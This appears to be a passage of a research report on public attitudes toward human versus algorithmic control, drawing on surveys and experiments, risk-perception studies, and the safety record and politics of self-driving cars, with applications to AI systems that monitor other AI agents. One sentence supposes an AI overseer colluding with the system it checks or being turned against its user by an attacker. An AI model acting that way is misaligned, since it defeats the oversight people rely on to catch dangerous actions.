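Better performance could cancel the preference for humans. Bansak and Paulson calculate that people would favor an algorithm and a human judge equally if the algorithm's crime rate were eight percentage points lower. For loans, their estimates imply that a default rate about one point lower would be enough. They call the average preference small to moderate, and performance as a whole mattered more than the type of decision-maker. Eight points is still a large difference, though. If the judge's rate were 30% and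 the algorithm's 22%, a town that kept the judge would have over a third more crimes by defendants released by mistake, assuming that the judge and the algorithm mistakenly released the same number of defendants.

People who are told that a machine performs well may also not believe it. After participants made their choices, Bansak and Paulson asked them whether humans or algorithms do better in the real world. In the court scenario, about 40% said that judges are both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and these people had chosen the human 63% of the time. The 33% who said the same of algorithms had chosen the algorithm 56% of the time. Both groups could see the performance figures when choosing, but they seem to have relied partly on what they already believed. Since the question came last, some may instead have adjusted their stated beliefs to match their choices.

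The preference for humans in the courts also differed by party, at 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats. That gap may since have closed or reversed. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans and fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats.

The experiment directly compared what people say with what they choose only once, and that comparison was about racial fairness, not human control. When asked for their top priority in the court scenario, 26% of respondents named equal false-alarm rates for white and minority defendants, and 20% named low false-alarm rates. But equality counted least in their choices. Respondents valued removing a 20-point gap between the groups about as much as cutting both groups' rates by three points. They may support equality more in principle than in practice,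 or they may have given the answer that seemed respectable. Demand for human control might also shrink when people have to give something up for it, but this result doesn't show that.

### How much human involvement people want

Bansak and Paulson offered only all-human and all-algorithm decisions, so their respondents couldn't choose the mixture that was so popular in the Quinnipiac poll. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) tested mixtures. In December 2019, 2,143 people in Britain chose between systems for processing work visas and parking permits. Every system used an algorithm, and the officials' share of the decision ranged from none to 75%. For parking permits, some respondents read that officials had little discretion and others read that they had a great deal.

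The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose a system.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

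Accuracy mattered several times as much as human involvement, and the effect of human involvement was clearly distinguishable from chance only for visas. The sizes of these effects depend partly on the ranges Horvath and colleagues chose, since going from 80% to 99% accuracy removes 19 of every 20 errors. Converting human involvement into an equivalent gain in accuracy makes the comparison fairer. For visas, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added eight points, so giving officials three-quarters of the decision had about the same effect as raising accuracy by five percentage points.

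Preferences for human control evidently depend on which humans would have it. Where officials had much discretion over parking permits, respondents seemed to want less human involvement. The most popular level was 25%, although the estimate is uncertain. They may have worried about favouritism and seen the algorithm as protection against it.

In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, respondents valued human involvement about as much when the algorithm was 80% accurate as when it was 99% accurate. The researchers had expected officials to matter more when the algorithm was less reliable, because somebody would need to catch its mistakes, but they found little sign of this. Either respondents did not see the official mainly as a safeguard against error, or they didn't think through how the features would work together. The right to appeal mattered at least twice as much to them as having officials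 make most of the decision. This suggests that people may care more about being able to challenge a decision than about who makes it, though the experiment did not specify who would hear the appeal.

In the experiment, people who said they would rather deal with an official than use an app also favoured more human involvement in visa decisions, while keen app users were largely indifferent. Knowledge about AI, as measured by a quiz, made no significant difference.

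Two details of the design limit what it can show about human control. Respondents learned how accurate the algorithm was but not how accurate the officials were, so they could have favoured officials because they believed officials make fewer mistakes. Respondents also never had to accept a system with no person in it, because even the fully automated option described an administrator who "processes the application", with the algorithm making 100% of the decision.

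### How far the preference survives

When people can see what they would give up for human control, most of the apparent consensus for it disappears, but a preference remains. We can't tell from the averages whether many people hold it weakly or a few hold it absolutely. If 7.6% of Bansak and Paulson's respondents had always chosen the human judge and everyone else had ignored the type of decision-maker, the gap would still have been 7.6 points. That share, about one person in 13, is close to the 14% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted a human alone to read their scans. In fact, some respondents leaned towards the algorithm and offset others who leaned towards the human.

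Someone with a mild preference for human control will accept an automated overseer once its advantage is large enough, but someone who refuses on principle will not accept it at any catch rate. *In Praise of Computation* describes both kinds of people. It reports that people given a simple choice across varied settings were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, and many others did not move at all.

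The conjoint experiments may make people look more flexible than they are. Participants lose nothing by choosing between invented judges, and a table of figures prompts them to compare options in a way that ordinary life does not. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model outperform human forecasters, and many still chose the human forecasts even though this reduced their likely earnings. The most they could earn, however, was ten dollars.

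People in these surveys and experiments were asked who should read a scan, release a defendant or issue a permit, but none were asked about AI that monitors other AI. Some people may find a second machine reassuring, and others may think it makes matters worse. The behaviour of Claude Code's users is more relevant, and many of them readily gave up approving commands. But they had chosen to use a coding agent, and most wanted to avoid interruptions, which is different from deciding that a machine should have the final word.

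## Are dread and unfamiliarity the reason?

Researchers began measuring dread and unfamiliarity in the 1970s, when they wanted to know why people fear some technologies more than others that kill far more people. In 1969 Starr had tried to infer from historical data how much risk society accepts. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives, when the benefits are equal. But Starr had assumed that society's existing balance of risks and benefits was about right. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly instead. Researchers call their method the psychometric paradigm, and it has four steps:

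1. People judge a varied list of hazards. The 1978 study had 30, including bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power, and its participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some judged each hazard's benefit to society and others its risk of death.
2. Everyone decides whether each risk is acceptable and, if it is too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be.
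3. Everyone rates each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. These cover whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far skill can prevent it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much gut-level dread it causes and how likely an accident is to be fatal.
4. The researchers average the ratings and use factor analysis to find scales that rise and fall together.

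Hazards that people rate as new, for example, also tend to get high ratings for delayed harm and poor understanding. Factor analysis replaces such a group of scales with one underlying score. With two factors, it approximates every rating as

*z* ≈ *aU* + *bD*

where *z* is a hazard's rating on one scale, measured from the average, *U* is the hazard's score for unfamiliarity and *D* is its score for dread. Each scale has its own *a* and *b*, which show how closely it follows each factor. In 1978, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings.

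Later studies added more hazards and scales. By 1987, when Slovic published *Perception of risk* in *Science*, the two factors had become dread and unfamiliarity, which he called "unknown risk". Dread now also covered hazards that distribute risks and benefits unequally.

Dread predicted what people want done about a hazard better than unfamiliarity did. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier the public thought it, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk mostly followed the number of deaths in an average year. The public could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk also depended on factors such as the potential for catastrophe. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor killed nobody immediately, yet it did enormous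 damage to the nuclear industry.

These findings explain why the public responds differently to different hazards, but not why people differ in their responses to the same hazard. The public may dread nuclear power more than bicycles and want it regulated more strictly, even if the people who dread it most want no more regulation than anyone else. So these findings alone cannot show that dread sustains the preference for human control over AI.

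### How well the two dimensions have held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 US adults surveyed online in 2013. The same two factors emerged and accounted for 84% of the variation. As before, people judged hazards that scored higher on dread to be riskier. But they judged hazards that scored higher on unfamiliarity to be less risky, and the two effects were about equally strong. This is probably partly because some of the hazards that worried people most, such as handguns and smoking, are well understood.

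When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other scales constant, newer hazards seemed riskier, but hazards that the people exposed to them understood poorly seemed safer. These estimates are rough because they rely on nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, but they suggest that "unfamiliarity" may be too broad a term for what makes people uneasy about a new technology.

The 2013 results also show a weaker connection between fearing a hazard and wanting something done about it. In 1978, the riskier a hazard seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the study's two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, which could be due to chance. The 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard but were close to satisfied with how safe handguns already were. They thought cars should be almost eight times safer, even though they considered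 cars less risky. So even if AI-based oversight scores high on dread, people may not demand tighter human control over it.

Dread and unfamiliarity are harder to separate in larger sets of hazards. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine scales. One main dimension, made up largely of dread, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Ratings of newness and of how well exposed people understand a risk followed this dimension at least as closely as the second one. If people who dread AI also find it strange, it will be hard to tell from a survey which feeling matters.

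The groupings also depend on which questions people are asked. In *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, 973 people rated consumer products, and familiarity grouped with usefulness and benefits instead of belonging to a separate "unknown" factor. People may be comfortable with familiar products because they find them useful, in which case familiarity without benefit would not reassure them.

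### Where AI falls

People's ratings of AI depend on what it does, so it has no single place on such a map. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Respondents often saw high risks and limited benefits. Across the statements, perceived benefit was more closely related to how positively people viewed a development (a standardised effect of 0.71) than perceived risk was (−0.50). This comparison may overstate the role of benefit, since asking whether something is "useful" is close to asking whether it is "positive", but it still counts against an explanation based on fear alone.

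Michel and Siegrist (2026) address human control more directly in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*. In March 2025 they asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland how much of each of 17 tasks AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Respondents also rated how objective each task was and how high the risks would be if errors occurred. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the tasks.

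| Task | Preferred AI share | Objectivity | Risk if errors occur | Wanted no AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 | 2% |
| Programming software | 62 | 62 | 52 | 4% |
| Planning an investment | 48 | 53 | 63 | 7% |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 | 17% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 | 13% |
| Driving a car | 28 | 60 | 71 | 21% |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 52 | 53 | 18% |
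| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 | 24% |

In their abstract, Michel and Siegrist write that people wanted more AI in more subjective tasks. Their regression and their discussion show the opposite, that people wanted more AI in more *objective* tasks. The regression table also contains a misprint. It gives the coefficient for risk as −0.07, which lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of −1.09 to −0.22. Recalculating it from the published averages gives −0.66, so the fitted equation is

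preferred AI share ≈ 14.8 + 1.06 × objectivity − 0.66 × risk

If two tasks are equally objective and one scores ten points higher on risk, people will on average want AI to do about seven points less of the riskier task.

Perceived risk alone predicts the preferred AI share less well, with a correlation of −0.30 across the 17 tasks. Two artistic tasks, composing a song and writing a novel, weaken the correlation because people saw little risk in them but still preferred a human. Without those two tasks, the correlation is −0.63.

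Even with objectivity included, the equation explains only about half of the variation between tasks. It predicts an AI share of 35 for court judgments, but people wanted 22. For programming, it predicts 47, but they wanted 62. People saw hiring and programming as almost equally risky, yet they wanted AI's share to be 36 points lower for hiring. The difference in objectivity accounts for only about 11 of those points. Hiring and court judgments both involve judging a person, and people may object to a machine doing that regardless of the risk.

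Michel and Siegrist also measured the seriousness of errors, not dread. A person can judge that a wrong diagnosis would be serious without dreading it. In the expected-loss formula, seriousness is *M*, the harm from a miss, and a larger *M* makes a higher catch rate more valuable. People who believe AI makes fewer serious errors should therefore want more of it as the stakes rise, unless they worry about rare disasters or about who has the right to decide. Michel and Siegrist told their respondents nothing about accuracy, so many of those who wanted less AI in dangerous tasks may have expected it to make more mistakes.

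Answers to the questions about trust support the same conclusion. People who agreed with statements like "AI makes fair decisions" and "AI is trustworthy" wanted AI to do more. Believing that AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice made no significant difference. If dread of a hostile machine were the main reason for wanting humans in charge, that belief should have mattered. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether AI was competent.

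### Self-driving cars in South Korea

Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, measured something closer to dread. In July 2019 they surveyed 2,000 South Korean adults, asking whether a future dominated by AI robots would be "a disaster for humanity" and whether intelligent robots can be daunting. They then tested how well the answers predicted acceptance of self-driving cars.

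With the other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived risk went with a fall of only 0.045 standard deviations in acceptance. The corresponding figures were 0.27 for a positive image of robots and 0.20 for seeing benefits in them. Trust and self-rated knowledge had no significant effect.

This is weaker evidence against dread than it looks. The risk questions were about robots in general, and someone can fear a robot-dominated future without fearing a car. Answers to the two questions were also only moderately correlated, which makes any effect look smaller. And a person who dreads robots will probably have a negative image of them, so holding image constant may remove part of the effect of dread. The simple correlation between perceived risk and acceptance was stronger, at about −0.16, but still much weaker than the correlations for image (0.46) and benefit (0.38).

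The strongest predictor, at 0.28, was how people would feel about driverless taxis if they drove a taxi for a living, partly because that question resembles the outcome being predicted. The averages are more informative. People's own attitude to self-driving cars was mildly favourable, at 1.3 on a scale from −5 to 5. When they imagined being taxi drivers, their average attitude was equivalent to −0.8. Their view evidently depended on who stood to lose from the cars as well as on how dangerous the cars seemed.

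### Other explanations

Several other motives could produce a preference for human control, and each makes a different prediction about AI-based oversight.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Dread | Resistance depends on the worst outcome people can imagine, even when the catch rate is high. |
| Unfamiliarity | Resistance fades as people use the technology. |
| Betrayal aversion | People forgive an overseer's misses more readily than harm it causes itself. |
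| Wish for control | Being able to overrule the machine matters more to people than better performance. |
| Expecting perfection | Support drops after a visible mistake, but drops less if people expected mistakes. |
| Distrust of companies | The same monitor gets more support when an independent body runs it. |
| Fear for jobs | Resistance is greatest where the monitor replaces paid reviewers. |

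People show betrayal aversion when they accept a higher total risk to avoid being harmed by something meant to protect them. Suppose a driver with one model of airbag has a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. With a second model, the chance is 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag itself kills the driver. In 10,000 such crashes, 200 drivers would die with the first model and 101 with the second, one of them because of the airbag. A driver who chooses the first model avoids the risk of being killed by the airbag but almost doubles the total risk of dying.

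*Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) reports five studies of choices like this. More people chose the safer option when the product would harm them through an omission instead of an action, when the researchers added positive imagery or a visual display of the risks, and when people were choosing for someone else. People with an intuitive thinking style also showed less betrayal aversion. Gershoff and Koehler attribute betrayal aversion to emotion because it weakened under conditions that dampen the emotional response.

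An AI overseer that misses a dangerous command harms the user by omission, so this failure should provoke relatively little betrayal aversion. An overseer that colludes with the system it checks, or that an attacker turns against the user, is more like the airbag that kills. People who insist on human control may have such a case in mind. If so, a low miss rate would not reassure them. The findings on choosing for others suggest that a person might accept AI-based oversight as public policy but refuse it on their own computer. Gershoff and Koehler studied consumer safety products, so these conclusions about AI-based oversight do not follow directly from their findings.

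The wish for control is hard to separate from dread because psychometric studies count lack of control as part of dread. In the 2013 ratings, uncontrollability correlated with the dread factor almost as strongly as the gut feeling of dread did. But wanting control for oneself is different from wanting some human to have it. Dietvorst's participants were more attached to their own forecasts than to a stranger's, and drivers may be similarly attached to their own driving because they rate their skill highly. Someone who mainly wants personal control would gain nothing if a company employee had the final word on an AI system's actions. Many Claude Code users gave up control they already had, so the wish for control can't be very strong among people who find exercising it tedious.

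Dietvorst's work is also the best evidence that people expect machines to be perfect, since participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes. But Michel and Siegrist cite an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which people acting as investors chose between a human fund manager and an algorithm. The participants didn't prefer the human or lose confidence in the algorithm after an error, apparently because they cared mainly about returns. People who receive regular reports of an AI overseer's overall results might judge it the same way.

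Surveys have not properly tested distrust of companies. In the South Korean study, Park and colleagues averaged a question about trusting robots with one about trusting the firms that make them, so their results can't show which mattered. Michel and Siegrist asked separately about trust in AI providers and in the authorities that regulate AI. People who trusted these institutions more also trusted AI itself more and, through that, wanted AI to do more, but there was no significant direct link between trusting the institutions and wanting AI to do more. This suggests that people may infer a machine's reliability partly from the institutions behind it. If so, independent testing of AI overseers could make them more acceptable without changing the software.

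Fear of losing jobs could explain some resistance to driverless taxis, which organised drivers have an interest in opposing. It doesn't explain resistance to automated checks on coding agents well, because the person clicking "approve" is usually a developer with other work to do. Job fears would be more relevant where companies employ people specifically to review an AI system's decisions.

### Does acceptance rise with use?

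If unfamiliarity were the main cause of resistance, that resistance should gradually fade as people use AI. *AGI imagined* predicts that as AI becomes familiar and useful, people will come to see it as ordinary infrastructure and allow it more autonomy. This forecast assumes that no serious harm occurs in the meantime. Brauner and colleagues cite some supporting evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues in which familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk.

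Other evidence points against unfamiliarity as the reason. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 to see whether negative views were a passing reaction to something new. Opinion did not improve, although more Americans were using AI. People's strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. The lack of improvement agrees with the Swiss surveys in which acceptance fell after ChatGPT's release, and with the Rutgers finding that daily users worry about as much as everyone else.

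In the South Korean survey, people who said they knew more about AI robots were somewhat more favourable to self-driving cars, with a correlation of 0.22. The link disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for sex, age, income, education and the other attitudes. People who know a lot about robots may be more accepting because of these other factors rather than because knowledge has reassured them.

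People who like a technology are more likely to use it, so comparisons between users and non-users should, if anything, overstate how much familiarity reduces worry. The fact that heavy use and worry coexist is therefore stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation. But a person can use a chatbot every day without encountering a system that blocks another AI's actions, so these surveys do not show how people would feel after a year with an AI overseer.

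Nuclear power became more familiar but remained dreaded. In 1978 it rated extremely high on both dread and unfamiliarity. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity, but it was still the most dreaded and had the second-highest perceived risk. Commercial aviation became less dreaded over the same period, as accidents and deaths declined. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both studies were too small for precise comparisons, but the contrast suggests that a visible safety record may reduce dread more than the passage of time does.

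Unfamiliarity could also change how people react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues proposed that an accident alarms people partly because they take it as a sign of future trouble. People learn little from one failure of a technology they understand well, but after a failure of an unfamiliar one, they may suspect that nobody understands the danger. If an AI overseer used by millions let through one spectacular mistake, people could reasonably wonder how many other users were exposed to the same flaw. Resistance might then be low for years and rise abruptly, and a survey taken before the accident would miss the role of unfamiliarity.

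### Separating the causes

Most of this evidence is correlational. Park and colleagues, Brauner and colleagues, and Michel and Siegrist all measured several attitudes in a single survey, so they can't show which attitude came first. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars for any reason may then rate robots as risky, useless and untrustworthy. Adding more attitudes to the regression doesn't solve this, and it may hide a real cause that acts through one of the added attitudes.

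Experiments can give better evidence by changing one thing at a time, as Gershoff and Koehler did when they turned a product's harmful action into an omission. Researchers could also try to raise dread directly. In work described by the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi showed people apocalyptic warnings about AI and found that they remained aware of its present harms. If a randomly chosen half of participants saw such warnings and were then more likely than the rest to demand human approval for an AI system's actions, dread would be the likely reason.

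Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only figures for its risks and did not know which technology the figures described. A similar experiment could give everyone the same catch rate, false-alarm rate and record of failures for a checker, but tell only half of them that it was an AI. Any difference in support would come from the label. The label could evoke distrust of AI companies or fear of betrayal as well as dread, so the experiment would also need to vary who runs the checker, whether it can cause harm itself and whether the user can overrule it.

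## What do self-driving cars show?

Self-driving cars are only an analogy for AI-based oversight, but they show how people respond when a machine turns out to be safer than the humans it replaces. They have a long public safety record, which automated overseers still lack, and they have had years of opinion polls, paying customers and organised opponents.

### How safe people say a car must be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) came close to isolating the effect of the word "self-driving". They asked how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before people would ride in it. Half the respondents considered a self-driving car and half considered a human driver with a known safety record. Everyone also rated their own driving. The three studies had 4,566 participants in total, and the researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance.

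In the first study, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Respondents who considered themselves safer drivers also required the car to be safer.

The 66% is less absurd than it looks, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average accident rate. If 10% of drivers caused half of all accidents, the other 90% would have 44% fewer accidents than the average. Most of them would then be in more danger in a car only 10% safer than average. The second study avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves among US drivers, since only half of drivers can be in the safer half. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People overrate themselves, but even someone who judged their own driving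 accurately could reasonably refuse a car that is only 10% safer than average.

People also demanded more of a machine than of a human. In the third study, they wanted, on average, a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. This is a moderate form of algorithm aversion, and not everyone shared it. In the second study, 19 people would have accepted a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, but only one would have accepted a human driver who ranked that low.

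In the third study, Shariff and colleagues also told a randomly chosen half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. This lowered their average self-rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. These participants then demanded less of human drivers, but not detectably less of self-driving cars. A high opinion of their own driving is therefore probably not the main reason people demand so much of self-driving cars, even though the two are correlated.

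### What the cars have done

Those respondents were judging hypothetical cars. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has since published a safety record that would satisfy many of them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. By its own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Three of its crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

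The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raised the injury figure using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The company also weighted the comparison towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, though it could not adjust for the time of day.

Outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Austin had slightly more of these crashes,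 though the sample there was small. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their mileage, so the results are not evidence about other companies' cars.

Waymo's researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of their papers. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the second, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that helps separate the effect of the software from that of newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the latest models.

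It is harder to tell whether Waymo is safer than the professional drivers it replaces. In July, a report from Hunter College in New York put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Its authors retracted the comparison within days because of discrepancies in the city's crash records, according to the policy journal Vital City. Waymo knows of no public data that would answer the question.

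The record is also too short for a confident comparison of deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 37,000 people die on the roads, or a little over one for every 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to only about three deaths.

Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the 82% doesn't apply to freeways. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports critics' concern that driverless cars create new safety problems, and cites Waymo's recall of its entire US fleet over a software fault that let the cars drive at speed in freeway work zones.

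That fault does not cancel the 82%, but it illustrates a risk that a single AI overseer would also carry, since one flaw can affect every copy at once. During a 2025 power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company had to suspend service.

### What waiting costs

If people accept only near-perfect self-driving cars, some will die in crashes that cars merely safer than human drivers would have avoided. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's attempt to estimate how many, and compares two imagined futures for the United States.

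| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths. The model calculates the lives saved, but the dates and percentages in the table are inputs. It works out how many people would die under a given set of assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. As RAND explains, it does not predict either rate. Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions, and an early launch saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

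The case for an early launch depends on people eventually buying the cars. The model allows for slow adoption at first, but if only 11% of people will ride in a car that is 10% safer, adoption could stall. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the best launch date was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving company at the time, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

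Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, after years of testing with safety drivers. This undercuts another of RAND's assumptions, that cars would improve quickly only once they were in wide use, so the public would have to accept mediocre cars to get excellent ones. Cities now face an easier choice than the one RAND modelled. On Waymo's figures, every million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about three injury crashes, even if the cars get no better.

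### What people say and what they do

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, as Rogelberg reported in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026). Pew also found that only 5% had ever ridden in one, though Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week.

The poll and the ridership are consistent, because the other 29% of US adults are more than 70 million people, more than enough to account for Waymo's riders. Those riders choose to use the service, and they have to live in one of the 11 metropolitan areas it serves. Their total number of trips is also still small compared with New York's taxi and ride-hailing trips, which Vital City puts at about 856,000 a day. Waymo's ridership shows that many people will trust a driverless car with their lives, but it is weak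 evidence of whether the wary majority is changing its mind.

It also can't show what everyone else on the road thinks. A passenger accepts the risk by getting in, but a cyclist in the next lane has no such choice, and imposed risk is part of what researchers mean by dread. In the Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*, the council's vice president, Aisha Chughtai, objects that the city should not allow experiments with driverless vehicles on its residents. A low crash rate partly answers her, since the cyclist is safer too, but it doesn't address the cyclist's lack of choice.

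### Who gets the blame

Several cities have considered a compromise that keeps a human on the loop, in which the car drives itself while a person inside watches and can take over. That person's presence may change who gets blamed for crashes, whether or not it prevents any.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, reports five experiments in which participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, the car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to correct the first one's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a 100-point scale.

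When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got more of the blame, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The difference was about 17 points in the first two studies, which used online workers, and 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points. The difference was consistently in the same direction, but it may be too small in the general public to matter much.

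In the first study, when a machine was driving and its backup failed to correct its error, the machine side received an average of 68 points of blame if the backup was also a machine, and 57 if the backup was human. A company could therefore face less blame by using a human monitor, even one who never prevents a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the county prosecutor cleared the company of criminal charges, while press coverage focused on the distracted backup driver.

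Such blame can be unfair to the monitor. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* describes an experiment in which people mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across situations of varying difficulty. Perhaps people avoid blaming a machine mainly when there is a person nearby to blame instead.

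An AI system that checks another AI system resembles the car with two machine drivers. If people react the same way to both, a company that replaced its automated check with a human approver might face less blame after a disaster, even if the approver let more dangerous commands through.

### Jobs, local control and safety

City politicians who want a person in the car usually mention safety, but they talk more about jobs. At a Boston hearing in July 2025, Councillor Enrique Pepén said his main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods of so many people". Another councillor complained that Waymo had mapped the streets without consulting residents first. Both remarks appear in Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, an article against such bans, so the quotations may have been chosen to support its case.

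The proposed laws are better evidence. Boston's ordinance would keep driverless cars out until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs, according to Bloomberg News' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo*. Even then, each car would need a human safety operator who could intervene. A Waymo spokesman called this a ban "based entirely on vibes". The council postponed its vote, according to The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*, and Boston still had no rules by the end of July 2026. In October, Petersen's *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (2026) described Boston-area groups warning a transportation committee of economic and safety risks.

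Minneapolis went further when its council passed an ordinance that would have required a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless ride-hailing car. According to MPR News, supporters argued that thousands of drivers could otherwise lose their work and that the delay would give the city time to study the cars. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, which his spokesman called "a back door ban". FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports that the council tried to override the veto on October 15. The vote was 7–5 in favor, short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

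In New York, the dispute was over whether to allow the cars at all. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxi services outside New York City but withdrew the plan on February 19, 2026. Bloomberg News' *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) quotes her office as citing conversations with stakeholders and legislators. The city itself let Waymo test eight cars, each with a specialist at the wheel. The cars had no reported collisions in seven months, but the permits then expired and the city has not renewed them.

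That clean record is weak evidence of safety. If each of the eight cars had driven 100 miles every day, they would have covered about 170,000 miles in total, and human drivers with the average crash rate in Waymo's comparison would probably also have had no injury crashes over that distance. Yet a longer test might not have changed the outcome, because drivers' incomes were also at stake. Vital City reports that 80% of New York's for-hire drivers have no other source of income. Waymo reportedly offered a $20 million fund for displaced workers, or about $111 for each of the city's 180,000 licensed drivers.

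State governors have blocked similar rules for trucks. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that required a human driver in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Both governors are at the end of their final terms, and their successors may be more receptive to the union.

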